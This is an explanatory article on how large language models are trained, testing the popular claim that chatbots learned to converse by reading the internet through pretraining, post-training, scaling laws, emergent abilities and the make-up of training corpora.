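# Language models and the claim that they learned to converse by reading the internet

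## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on models of this kind. In the summer of 2020 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, unveiled GPT-3 and let a small number of outsiders try it. In 2022 the company released ChatGPT, a version of the technology built for conversation, to the public. Journalists had to explain to readers with no background in computing how a machine had come to write and chat, often in only one paragraph.

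A common explanation is, roughly, that a chatbot is a deep reinforcement-learning system that learned to converse by reading the internet. Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward, and "deep" means that the system learns using artificial neural networks with many layers. The explanation has no identifiable originator, and people repeat parts of it more often than the whole.

### How the press described GPT-3

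GPT-3 generated the most quoted wording of the part of the claim about reading. On 8 September 2020 The Guardian ran an opinion column assembled from the model's output, which included the line "I taught myself everything I know just by reading the internet". Fox News repeated the line that week, an explainer from RMIT University in Melbourne opened with it, and Laura Smith quoted it in California Magazine in 2021.

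The line is poor evidence of how OpenAI trained its models. Liam Porr, a computer science student, and a Guardian editor gave GPT-3 a brief and an opening paragraph. Tobitt (2020) reported in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* that Porr generated eight articles and the editor combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. Models like GPT-3 generate plausible text, and a robot columnist might plausibly write that it had taught itself by reading.

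Human writers used similar terms, though. Tobitt wrote that GPT-3 "has essentially scoured the internet". In November 2020 The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020) told readers that the system had spent months analysing thousands of digital books, the whole of Wikipedia and nearly a trillion words from blogs, social media and the rest of the internet (later in the article, "more than a trillion"). The philosopher David Chalmers was more careful, writing in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)* (2020) that the training data drew on a database that "contains much of the internet", along with books and Wikipedia. HackerNoon's *ChatGPT Explained in 5 Minutes*, a video transcript from soon after ChatGPT's release, went further and described the training data as including pretty much the whole internet.

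That transcript also comes closest to the full claim, because it introduces ChatGPT as a model "based on reinforcement learning". Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017) applied that label to their own system three years before GPT-3, in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*. OpenAI's researchers instead called GPT-3 an "autoregressive language model" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), meaning one that produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it.

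### Four assertions in one sentence

The popular sentence bundles together four assertions, and any one of them could hold while the others fail.

According to the claim, the system is a deep reinforcement learner. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024) gives a clear example of such a learner that has nothing to do with language: researchers at Princeton trained a network to adjust the magnetic field inside a fusion reactor. Each adjustment the network proposed during training received a grade, and the procedure pushed the network towards adjustments with better grades. Calling a chatbot a deep reinforcement learner implies that it, too, learned mainly by trying things and receiving grades.

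Another part of the claim is that the models learned from internet text. Even the newspaper accounts list books alongside web pages, and a chatbot can learn from quite different material. Vice reported that an earlier experimental bot from Google learned from thousands of film subtitles and the logs of a technical-support chat.

Calling the process "reading" is a further claim. A person who reads a page normally takes in what it means and can say afterwards what was on it. Whether a language model does anything comparable is a separate question from whether it was trained on web pages. The word also fails to distinguish between training a model on a stored copy of web text and letting a finished chatbot look pages up while it talks. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2021), puzzling over a dialogue with GPT-3, asked whether it had "any type of live access to the internet",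 having gathered that it did not. Porr's explanation to Tobitt could easily have caused such confusion, since he said that the model finds which strings of words go with a prompt most often "on the internet", as if it were running a search. The two uses have since become harder to tell apart because, as TechRadar's *How does ChatGPT know so much about everything?* points out, some versions of ChatGPT can browse and others cannot.

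The last part of the claim is the result, that the system became conversant. In ordinary English, a person who is conversant *with* a subject knows it well, as a lawyer is conversant with tax law. Because the word resembles "conversation", popular writing about chatbots also uses it to mean able to converse. Either ability can exist without the other. A person can be good at conversation without knowing any tax law, for example. The line in the Guardian column is about knowledge ("everything I know"). The New York Times was describing conversation when it wrote that GPT-3 "will start chatting with you" if first shown some human dialogue, and that this talent breaks down after a few exchanges.

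### The basic vocabulary

One short example can illustrate most of the technical terms. India Today NE's *From chatbots to personal AI* (2026) uses the phrase "Tea grows in ___", where "Assam" is a good guess for the gap.

A model processes text as **tokens**, which are words or parts of words, rather than working directly with letters or ideas. "Tea" might be one token, while "magnetohydrodynamics" would be split into several. Software gives each token a number, which for "time" might be 23,342 in RMIT's illustration. A model's **corpus** is the body of text developers train it on. A small corpus might consist of Shakespeare's plays.

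A **language model** is a system that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it, written P(next token | previous tokens). After "Tea grows in", a decent model might assign 0.2 to "Assam", 0.1 to "China" and almost nothing to "although" (the figures are invented). A very crude language model can be built just by counting words. According to RMIT's explainer, about 7% of English words are "the", so a program that picks words by frequency alone will produce strings like "the the is night aware". A program that counts pairs and triples of words does better, and may well follow "out of" with "time".

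Current systems replace the counting with a **neural network**, a layered series of calculations loosely modelled on brain cells. One network might use the pixel values of a photograph to calculate the probability that it shows a cat. A language model uses the numbers that represent the preceding tokens to calculate the probability of every possible next token. GPT-3 does this in 96 layers.

A **parameter** is a number inside the network that training can change. The standard example is the weight on a connection between two artificial neurons. At a weight of 0.5, the connection passes on half of the signal it receives, and training may change the weight to 0.6. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. The New York Times wrote that GPT-3 "identified" them during its months of training, which is misleading because Brown and colleagues fixed the number beforehand and training then found the values.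 They built eight versions of the model in different sizes, starting at 125 million parameters.

In **self-supervised learning**, the correct answers come from the training data itself. For example, the training program takes "Tea grows in Assam" from the corpus, hides the last word, compares the model's probabilities with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters to make "Assam" slightly more probable. Because nobody has to label the text, the method can use a corpus far too large for people to annotate.

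In **reinforcement learning**, the model produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the model to get higher rewards. This doesn't require a hidden word for the model to predict. Suppose the model writes two answers to a question about where tea grows, and people prefer the clear one to the rambling one. Giving the clear answer a higher reward makes similar answers more probable in future.

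Developers use both methods, at different times. **Pretraining** is the first and broadest stage, and consists mostly of next-token prediction on a very large corpus. It produces a **base model**, which continues text and has not been trained as an assistant. Kelsey Piper gives an example in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). She typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. The model continued the sentence in the style of a history textbook, with invented details about a president who resigned under fire, and did not name Rutherford Hayes. **Post-training** covers everything after pretraining, such as further training on sample questions paired with good answers.

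| Stage | What the model trains on | What the adjustments favour | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining | A very large corpus | The token that actually comes next | A base model, which continues text |
| 2. Post-training: imitation | Example requests and conversations with good answers | Answers like the examples | A model that follows instructions |
| 3. Post-training: reinforcement learning | The model's own answers, each with a score | Answers that score higher | The assistant that people use |

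Piper gives the stages in this order for today's chatbots, and the HackerNoon transcript gives the same order for ChatGPT. The transcript also has three steps but divides them differently. It starts from an already pretrained model and counts gathering people's rankings and using them as separate steps. Companies differ in the details and may repeat a stage.

### "It just predicts the next word"

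People who think the popular claim gives language models too much credit usually answer with the slogan that these systems "just predict the next word". Gleb Lisikh, in *The AI reasoning myth*, calls them "supercharged autocomplete engines" and argues that word prediction remains their core trick however large they grow. In 2024 The New Atlantis described the idea as almost a trope. Critics use it to argue that language models understand nothing, or that progress will soon slow.

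The two slogans developed in the same articles. The New York Times piece that described the model as analysing the internet for months also said that GPT-3's designers had given it a single job, guessing the next word. Fat Tail Daily's *AI for Dummies* (2026), an investment newsletter, still combines them in one passage, which says that a model only predicts the next word and learned to do so "from all that reading". The slogans are compatible, because one describes where the material came from and the other describes what the program does with it.

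To begin with, the phrase "just predicts the next word" leaves out all of post-training, the work done after the text predictor is finished. Piper bases her case on this omission. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter" to her question, the GPT-2 base model treated the instruction as more text to continue and produced prose about a Mrs. Taylor. A model with instruction training at least attempts the verse. She concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in chatbots comes from post-training. Her experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, as she concedes, and her comparison therefore mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of size. Brown and colleagues also found that GPT-3, without any post-training, could answer 64.3% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, when given only a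 plain instruction, and 71.2% when the prompt included some worked examples.

One of Piper's readers defended the slogan in the comments, arguing that every language model at every stage is a next-token predictor, that later training shifts the distribution of predictions, and that nearly all of the information is in the base model anyway. He has a point about the mechanics, since a chatbot after post-training still produces probabilities for the next token and builds its answer one token at a time. But post-training changes what those probabilities mean. In a base model, they estimate how a text from the corpus would continue. After reinforcement learning has adjusted the parameters, they also reflect which answers earned high scores, and to that extent they no longer predict what anyone on the internet would have written. According to a 2024 article in The New Atlantis, such adjustments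 were usually small but likely to grow.

Downes (2026), in *“Next-token predictor” is the wrong mental model for LLMs*, illustrates the difference with a chess comparison from the blogger Garrin McGoldrick. One program names the move that a grandmaster would most likely play in a given position. Another names the move most likely to win, having learned partly from games that it generated itself. Both output a next move, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second program a next-move predictor. How well this fits chatbots depends on how much of their ability comes from reward, which the comparison takes for granted.

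The slogan also leaves out what happens inside the network. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues this point by analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing long division is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, a network trained to predict tokens need not work by looking up which token tends to follow which. The essay cites research at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, on how that model judges where a line of text should break. The researchers found that it represents and compares quantities using an elaborate geometry of spirals, which is nothing like a table of word frequencies. This is a good argument against inferring a crude mechanism from a simple training goal. It doesn't by itself establish that the mechanism amounts to thinking, although the essay says it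 looks like "good, normal thinking".

The claim about reading the internet also leaves things out, most importantly the people involved. Somebody chose the text for the corpus. For ChatGPT, OpenAI then trained the model on examples of conversation and had people rank its answers from best to worst. A reader who hears only that a machine taught itself online will not suspect that people did any of this. The term "deep reinforcement learning" suggests the later training but omits pretraining, in which the model learns from text that people wrote and receives no reward for its own answers.

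## Learning by predicting the next piece of text

During pretraining, a program repeats the prediction and adjustment from the "Tea grows in Assam" example many times, working on many passages at once in each round. GPT-3 went through roughly 100,000 rounds, most covering about 3.2 million tokens.

### One training step

Software first splits a sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris" into tokens, which for GPT-3 averaged about 0.7 of a word each. The model then uses the tokens before "Paris" to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. Before training, they are close to arbitrary. After some training, the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.1 and spread the rest over "a", "the", "Lyon" and thousands of other tokens.

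The program then scores the prediction. The score is the **loss**, which equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token:

loss = −ln P(true token | previous tokens)

If the model gives "Paris", the true next token, a probability of 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. At 0.8, the loss is about 0.22. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero, while a probability near zero gives a very large loss, so confident wrong predictions are penalized heavily. Only the true token's probability enters the formula, so favoring "Lyon" over "banana" doesn't reduce the loss, even though "Lyon" is a more sensible wrong answer. Researchers usually report the average loss over many tokens, called the **cross-entropy loss**.

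The adjustment uses **gradient descent**. For each parameter, the program calculates the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It then moves the parameter a small distance the other way:

new value = old value − learning rate × slope

Suppose a parameter stands at 0.5 and its slope is 2. With a learning rate of 0.00006, the figure for the full-size GPT-3, the new value is 0.49988. Practical training programs use refined versions of this rule that work on the same principle. One step changes billions of parameters by tiny amounts. The program averages over a whole batch of text, so it won't make a change that helps with "Paris" but harms thousands of other predictions.

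The correction is also larger when the prediction is worse. The network computes a raw score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the true token's score is that token's probability minus 1. If the true token is "Paris", a probability of 0.1 gives a slope of −0.9, which pushes the score up much more strongly than the slope of −0.2 at a probability of 0.8.

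To predict "Paris" after "is", the network must use "France", two tokens earlier. GPT models do this with **attention**, the central mechanism of the transformer, a network design from 2017. At each position, the network calculates a weight for that position and every earlier one, then combines their information in proportion to the weights. At "is", it might give "France" a weight of 0.5, "capital" 0.3 and "The" almost nothing (invented figures). The weights depend on the text, and training adjusts the parameters that produce them. The network can access a name from a thousand tokens back as easily as the previous word, if the name still fits in the **context window**, the stretch of text the model can process at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens.

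### What a lower loss rewards

Learning some grammar or geography lowers a network's loss only by improving its predictions of text, and grammar lowers it far more. Suppose that knowing grammar lowers the loss by 1 at each token of a 1,000-token passage, or 1,000 in total. Knowing the French capital lowers it by 2.08 (from 2.30 to 0.22) at a single token, in the few passages where it comes up. Early in training, the network can therefore improve most by learning common words and ordinary word order. As it gets these right, the corrections for them shrink, and rarer or harder predictions make up more of the remaining loss.

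Some of these predictions require facts. "Lyon" would be grammatical after "The capital of France is", but predicting "Paris" instead requires knowledge of geography. Others require a sense of style, since "hereinafter" is a more reasonable guess in a contract than in a recipe. When a web page gives a sentence in English and then in French, a network that can translate will predict the French much more easily. OpenAI filtered GPT-2's training text to keep only English, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, and Brown and colleagues note that the model still showed some ability to translate between the two languages. Inference also helps. After "Anna is older than Ben, and Ben is older than Carl, so the oldest is", the best guess is "Anna", whether or not that sentence appears in the corpus.

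*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3, applies similar reasoning to arithmetic. At first, the easiest way for a network to predict sums is to memorise a table of them. But a large enough corpus contains far more sums than the table can hold, and eventually a general procedure for adding takes up less room and predicts better. The argument is plausible but does not show that GPT-3 had acquired such a procedure. Brown and colleagues offer some evidence that it had. They searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions and 2,000 three-digit subtractions in their tests, and found only 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions. The model also sometimes failed to carry a 1, which would be an odd mistake if it were looking up answers. The search covered only two ways of writing each problem, so it could have missed others, but GPT-3 was probably calculating in some way.

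Models tend to learn grammar first and the rest later because of the sizes of the gains, but the order isn't fixed. Brown and colleagues' second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, fits this tendency. When American readers saw its short news articles alongside human ones, they identified the source correctly 55% of the time (guessing gives 50%), yet the same model solved two-digit additions only about half the time. This compares models of different sizes, though, and doesn't follow one model through its training.

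A skill can also be too hard to learn through next-token prediction, even if it would lower the loss. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to judge whether a string of 50 binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. When only a quarter of the training examples included step-by-step solutions, models trained by next-token prediction alone did no better than chance. Reinforcement learning afterwards quickly raised their accuracy.

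### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI's first GPT, from 2018, had about 100 million parameters. At that time, researchers used next-token prediction mainly to prepare a network for other tasks. They pretrained the network on general text and then trained it further on labelled examples of one task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They didn't have to design a new network for every task, but each task still needed its own labelled examples, often thousands or hundreds of thousands.

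OpenAI used GPT-2 to test how much a model could do without that second stage. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained the model on millions of web pages and then gave it a document followed by questions about it. On CoQA, a test built from conversations about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. That matched or beat three of four earlier systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 CoQA examples. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, did much worse without a document, answering only 4% of the questions correctly on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries.

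GPT-3 kept almost the same design as GPT-2, with about 117 times as many parameters. It scored 85 on CoQA, a few points below people, and 29.9% on Natural Questions. This was more than many researchers had expected from size alone. Brown and colleagues quote a paper reporting that a recent doubling in model size had gained only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. That paper concluded that further growth by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 raised the best score on LAMBADA from 68.0% to 86.4%. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which is enthusiastic about large models, also admits that its author had thought returns might be tailing off by 100 billion parameters.

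### Learning from examples in the prompt

A user can get a pretrained model to do a task by showing it a few solved examples. Given "sea = mer, bread = pain, cheese =", a good model assigns a high probability to "fromage", even though the prompt contains no instruction to translate. Brown and colleagues called this **in-context learning**. A **few-shot** prompt contains several examples, typically between 10 and 100 in their tests. A one-shot prompt contains one example, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. The model's parameters don't change, so nothing it gets from the examples carries over to the next prompt.

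Next-token prediction encourages a model to use earlier examples in a text to predict later ones, because ordinary text is full of repeated patterns. In a glossary or a list of exam answers, a model that picks up the format from the first nineteen entries will predict the twentieth better. Over many such documents, training reinforces the calculations that improve these predictions.

Brown and colleagues compared the three kinds of prompt on a wide range of tasks, including some with deliberately garbled words. The table gives the percentage of answers that the full-size GPT-3 got right.

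| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Analogies from American college entrance exams | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Removing stray characters from inside a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word whose letters have shifted round | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

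When given examples, GPT-3 beat the 57% average of college applicants on analogy questions, yet it almost always failed at the simpler task of reversing the letters in a word. This may be partly because it processes text as tokens rather than individual letters. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance.

The benefit of examples also grew with the size of the model. Brown and colleagues wrote the LAMBADA task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise to make clear that the answer had to be one word. This format raised the full GPT-3's accuracy by about 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20.

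It is unclear whether GPT-3 learns something new from the examples or only uses them to identify which of its existing skills to apply. Brown and colleagues suspected that the answer varies by task. Nobody can learn French from a page of examples, so the ability to translate must come from pretraining. The model is more likely to have learned the garbled-word tasks from the examples, because few web pages contain anything like them and it could hardly do them from an instruction alone. The researchers also defined made-up words and asked for sentences using them. For "Gigamuru", defined as a Japanese musical instrument, the model wrote a natural sentence about a gift from an uncle. For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it used the right tense but misspelled the word as "screeghed".

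### Scaling laws

OpenAI could justify the expense of GPT-3 partly because a large model's loss is predictable. Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020 that loss falls along a smooth curve, called a power law, as models grow. GPT-3 followed this curve closely as computation increased another hundredfold.

The best-known formula is two years younger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to their final losses:

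L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average loss per token at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. Nobody can be sure, for example, what comes after "My favourite colour is". A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. A and B set the size of those two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, making the network ten times larger divides A/N^α by about 2.2, and using ten times more text divides B/D^β by about 1.9.

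Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, which corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the true token. An older model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, and its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.99. Training either model took about the same amount of computation, which is roughly 6 × N × D. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test, and Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that most large models of the time, including GPT-3, were too big for the amount of text they had trained on.

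Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times more computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. They blamed the difference on how the earlier team had reduced the learning rate during training. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found that this had little effect on the recommended proportions and that other settings mattered more, including a warm-up period at the start of training that was too long for small models.

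The fitted values themselves turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, had no access to the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the published charts. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. There were two causes. The paper had rounded its numbers, which matters a great deal for an exponent (writing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens). And the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, as the original authors confirmed. The corrected formula is

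L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

This gives about 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. The ranking stays the same, and the recommended ratio becomes about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with what Hoffmann and colleagues had found by two other methods. E, the estimate of how unpredictable text is, rose from 1.69 to 1.82, which is a reason not to treat it as a measured property of English.

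Later work has mostly refined this picture. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that accounts of the original models' sizes differ by up to 15.2%, but that these discrepancies hardly change the recommended ratio. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified formula that, in one comparison, roughly halved the prediction error within the range of the fitted models. Far outside that range, its advantage varied from slight to large, depending on the training runs used to fit it. The ratio of 20 to 1 also minimizes only the compute needed to reach a given loss in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers often train a small model on far more text than this ratio recommends, because a small model takes less compute to run.

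### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

A developer who can forecast a model's loss still may not know what the model will be able to do, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and a particular skill may affect very little of that text. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens falls from 2.30 to 0.22, the overall average falls by about 0.00002. No one would notice this on a chart of the loss, even though the model had gone from getting most sums wrong to getting most of them right.

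Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, but it did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. Skilled forecasters had predicted that the best score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, which Chinchilla passed more than a year early.

Some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full model got 80.2% right. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as **emergent** if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. According to the paper, extrapolating from smaller models' results could not have predicted such abilities, and further growth might produce more of them.

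Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the jumps come largely from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model must produce a four-digit number, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily with size, from 20% to 50% to 80%. If only a fully correct number counts, and errors are independent, the score goes from 0.2% to 6% to 41%. Multiple-choice tests can also hide progress, because raising the probability of the right option from 10% to 30% doesn't change the score while another option stands at 40%.

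The objection applies to GPT-3's arithmetic, since Brown and colleagues counted only exactly correct answers. It doesn't explain every pattern, because most of the garbled-word tasks also required a complete answer, yet performance on them improved fairly smoothly with size. It also doesn't make performance predictable in the way that matters to users, since someone adding up an invoice needs the right total, and getting three digits out of four doesn't help. Researchers can use a smoother measure to foresee the jump only if they choose it before they have the larger model and know how it translates into complete answers.

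Later research has sought finer measurements. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Hu and colleagues on predicting emergent abilities with "infinite resolution evaluation". Finer tests are useful because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts looks identical to one that never solves it, unless researchers let both try thousands of times. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still discusses emergence as an exception to an otherwise smooth trend. It also discusses inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse at a task than smaller ones, and grokking, in which a network abruptly begins to handle new examples correctly long after memorising its training examples.

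## What "reading the internet" consists of

Developers take most of their pretraining text from saved copies of web pages, and they discard most of those copies before training. They usually get the copies from Common Crawl, a non-profit that saves web pages in bulk and lets anyone download them.

### From web page to training text

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail. It is a report by the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, on a family of models whose data and code are public. The institute started from 104 Common Crawl archives. A program first removed each page's formatting code and kept the text. Simple rules then discarded pages that came from a list of spam and adult sites, were very short or very long, had too many symbols, or kept repeating themselves. Another program identified the language and dropped pages that contained no English.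 These steps cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

The institute removed 67% of the remaining documents as exact copies, then 23% of the rest as near copies, such as the same article on two sites with different headers. It also cut long passages that recurred across pages, keeping at least one copy of each. That left 9.7 billion documents.

Classifiers then sorted the pages into 24 topics and gave each page a quality score. The quality classifier was trained on good examples, which included chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and bad examples, which were a sample of general web text. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful explanation, and a factual error would hardly affect the score. The institute left out low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times.

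The last decision was how much of each topic to include. The institute trained many small models on different mixtures, fitted equations to predict test results from the mixture, and chose the mixture with the best predicted results. That mixture gave science, mathematics and software far more weight than they have on the web, so a programming tutorial had a better chance of being used than the tomato page. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the corpus, or one in 80 of those at the start.

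OpenAI had used a simpler version of this process for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues began with 45 terabytes of compressed text from 41 monthly crawls between 2016 and 2019. They kept pages that resembled collections they already considered good and removed near duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes. They then added four smaller collections and set each source's share of the training examples.

| Source | Weight | Average passes | Tokens available |
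|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |

The number of passes is the weight times the 300 billion training tokens, divided by the tokens available. For the crawl, that is 0.60 × 300 / 410, or 0.44, so GPT-3 trained on less than half of the filtered crawl text. It trained on all of Wikipedia more than three times. (The weights are rounded and add up to 101%. The figure for WebText2 doesn't quite fit, since a 22% weight implies about 3.5 passes.) The two book collections together made up 16% of the mixture.

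### Corpora of 2025 and 2026

Recent corpora are tens of times larger than GPT-3's, and some developers now publish a good deal about them. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the American company Arcee. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained largely on data NVIDIA had released. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports on Soofi S, which the German government funded.

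| Source | Training tokens | Some published shares | Synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | 5.9 trillion | Web pages 76.1%, academic documents 13.6%, code 6.9% | None in the main stage, about 58% of a further 100 billion tokens |
| *Motif 3* | 12.5 trillion | About 70% from NVIDIA's public data | Included |
| Sirovatka and colleagues | 17 trillion | Three phases in the ratio 13:4:3 | Over 8 trillion tokens generated |
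| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 20 trillion | Web text, original and synthetic, 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second | Included in the web share and elsewhere |
| Droste and colleagues | About 27 trillion | German 15.3% of the data assembled for the second phase | Included |

Code makes up a modest share of most published mixtures. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares four of them and reports code shares of 12.0% for SmolLM3, 7.1% for a sample of Olmo 3's data, 6.1% for Marin and zero for C4, an older corpus made entirely of cleaned web text.

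The share of text that comes from books is harder to find. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) lists books and medical textbooks among its sources, while Olmo 3's main corpus has no separate book collection apart from Wikibooks, a site of free textbooks. It includes 84 million academic documents, which the institute gathered with its own crawler. The crawler obeyed website owners' instructions not to crawl and did not bypass paywalls. Software then removed documents such as bank statements, which contain personal details and were never meant for publication, but kept research papers with their authors' names. Droste and colleagues publish the exact amounts of licensed text they used but describe its contents only through summary statistics.

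The largest change in training data since GPT-3 is the use of synthetic text, which other language models write. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large's corpus, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting web pages. A model might turn a page into questions and answers or make it sound more like a lesson. Trinity Large's training text came from a 20-trillion-token mixture. If all the generated text went into that mixture, about two-fifths of it was synthetic. Most of this material still originates on the web, but the model being trained gets another model's version of it, including any errors introduced in the rewriting.

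NVIDIA used similar methods for law, including having the language model Qwen3 write 5.4 million summaries of court cases. Adding NVIDIA's legal datasets to the later training of a smaller model raised its average accuracy on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, from 64.6% to 74.7%. Developers therefore choose and generate text to improve particular skills, rather than just collecting whatever is online.

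These examples come from developers who chose to be open about their training data. According to Droste and colleagues, most developers who release a model say little about the data beyond the total number of tokens.

### Books from outside the web

Three authors sued Anthropic, and the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the company acquired millions of books. In early 2021, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror.

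Books3 was already in use elsewhere. *The Pile* (2021), which documents a public training corpus, traces Books3 to a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. The paper explains that books help with storytelling and with learning connections across long texts.

In 2024, Anthropic began buying printed books instead. It spent many millions of dollars on millions of copies, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Its engineers then selected subsets of the pirated and scanned books for training and tested which subsets produced better models. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company came to value well-edited books most highly because its customers wanted Claude to write well.

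The judge ruled that training models on the books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use under American copyright law, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. The order doesn't establish which books were used to train which version of Claude, partly because Anthropic had withdrawn a spreadsheet showing what was in its data mixtures. But it shows that "reading the internet" is a poor description of Claude's training data, since some of the text came from paper books that Anthropic had bought and scanned.

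### Compared with a person

A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day reads about 44 million words a year. At three-quarters of a word per token, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains roughly 11.25 trillion words, which would take this person about 257,000 years to read. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take about 5,000 years. These figures include repeated text every time it appears and are based on the same reading speed for computer code and prose, although people read code more slowly.

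Soofi S trained on its 27 trillion tokens between 24 March and 13 May 2026, using up to 512 processors. For most of the run, each adjustment of the parameters used 3,072 passages, or about 25 million tokens. Our reader would need over five months to read the text used in one adjustment.

Children learn to speak from far less language than this. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that a child needs under 100 million words. A child who hears 20,000 words a day would hear that many in just under 14 years. The paper also estimates that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much and still do worse than people on many tests. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains over 100,000 times as many words as a child needs.

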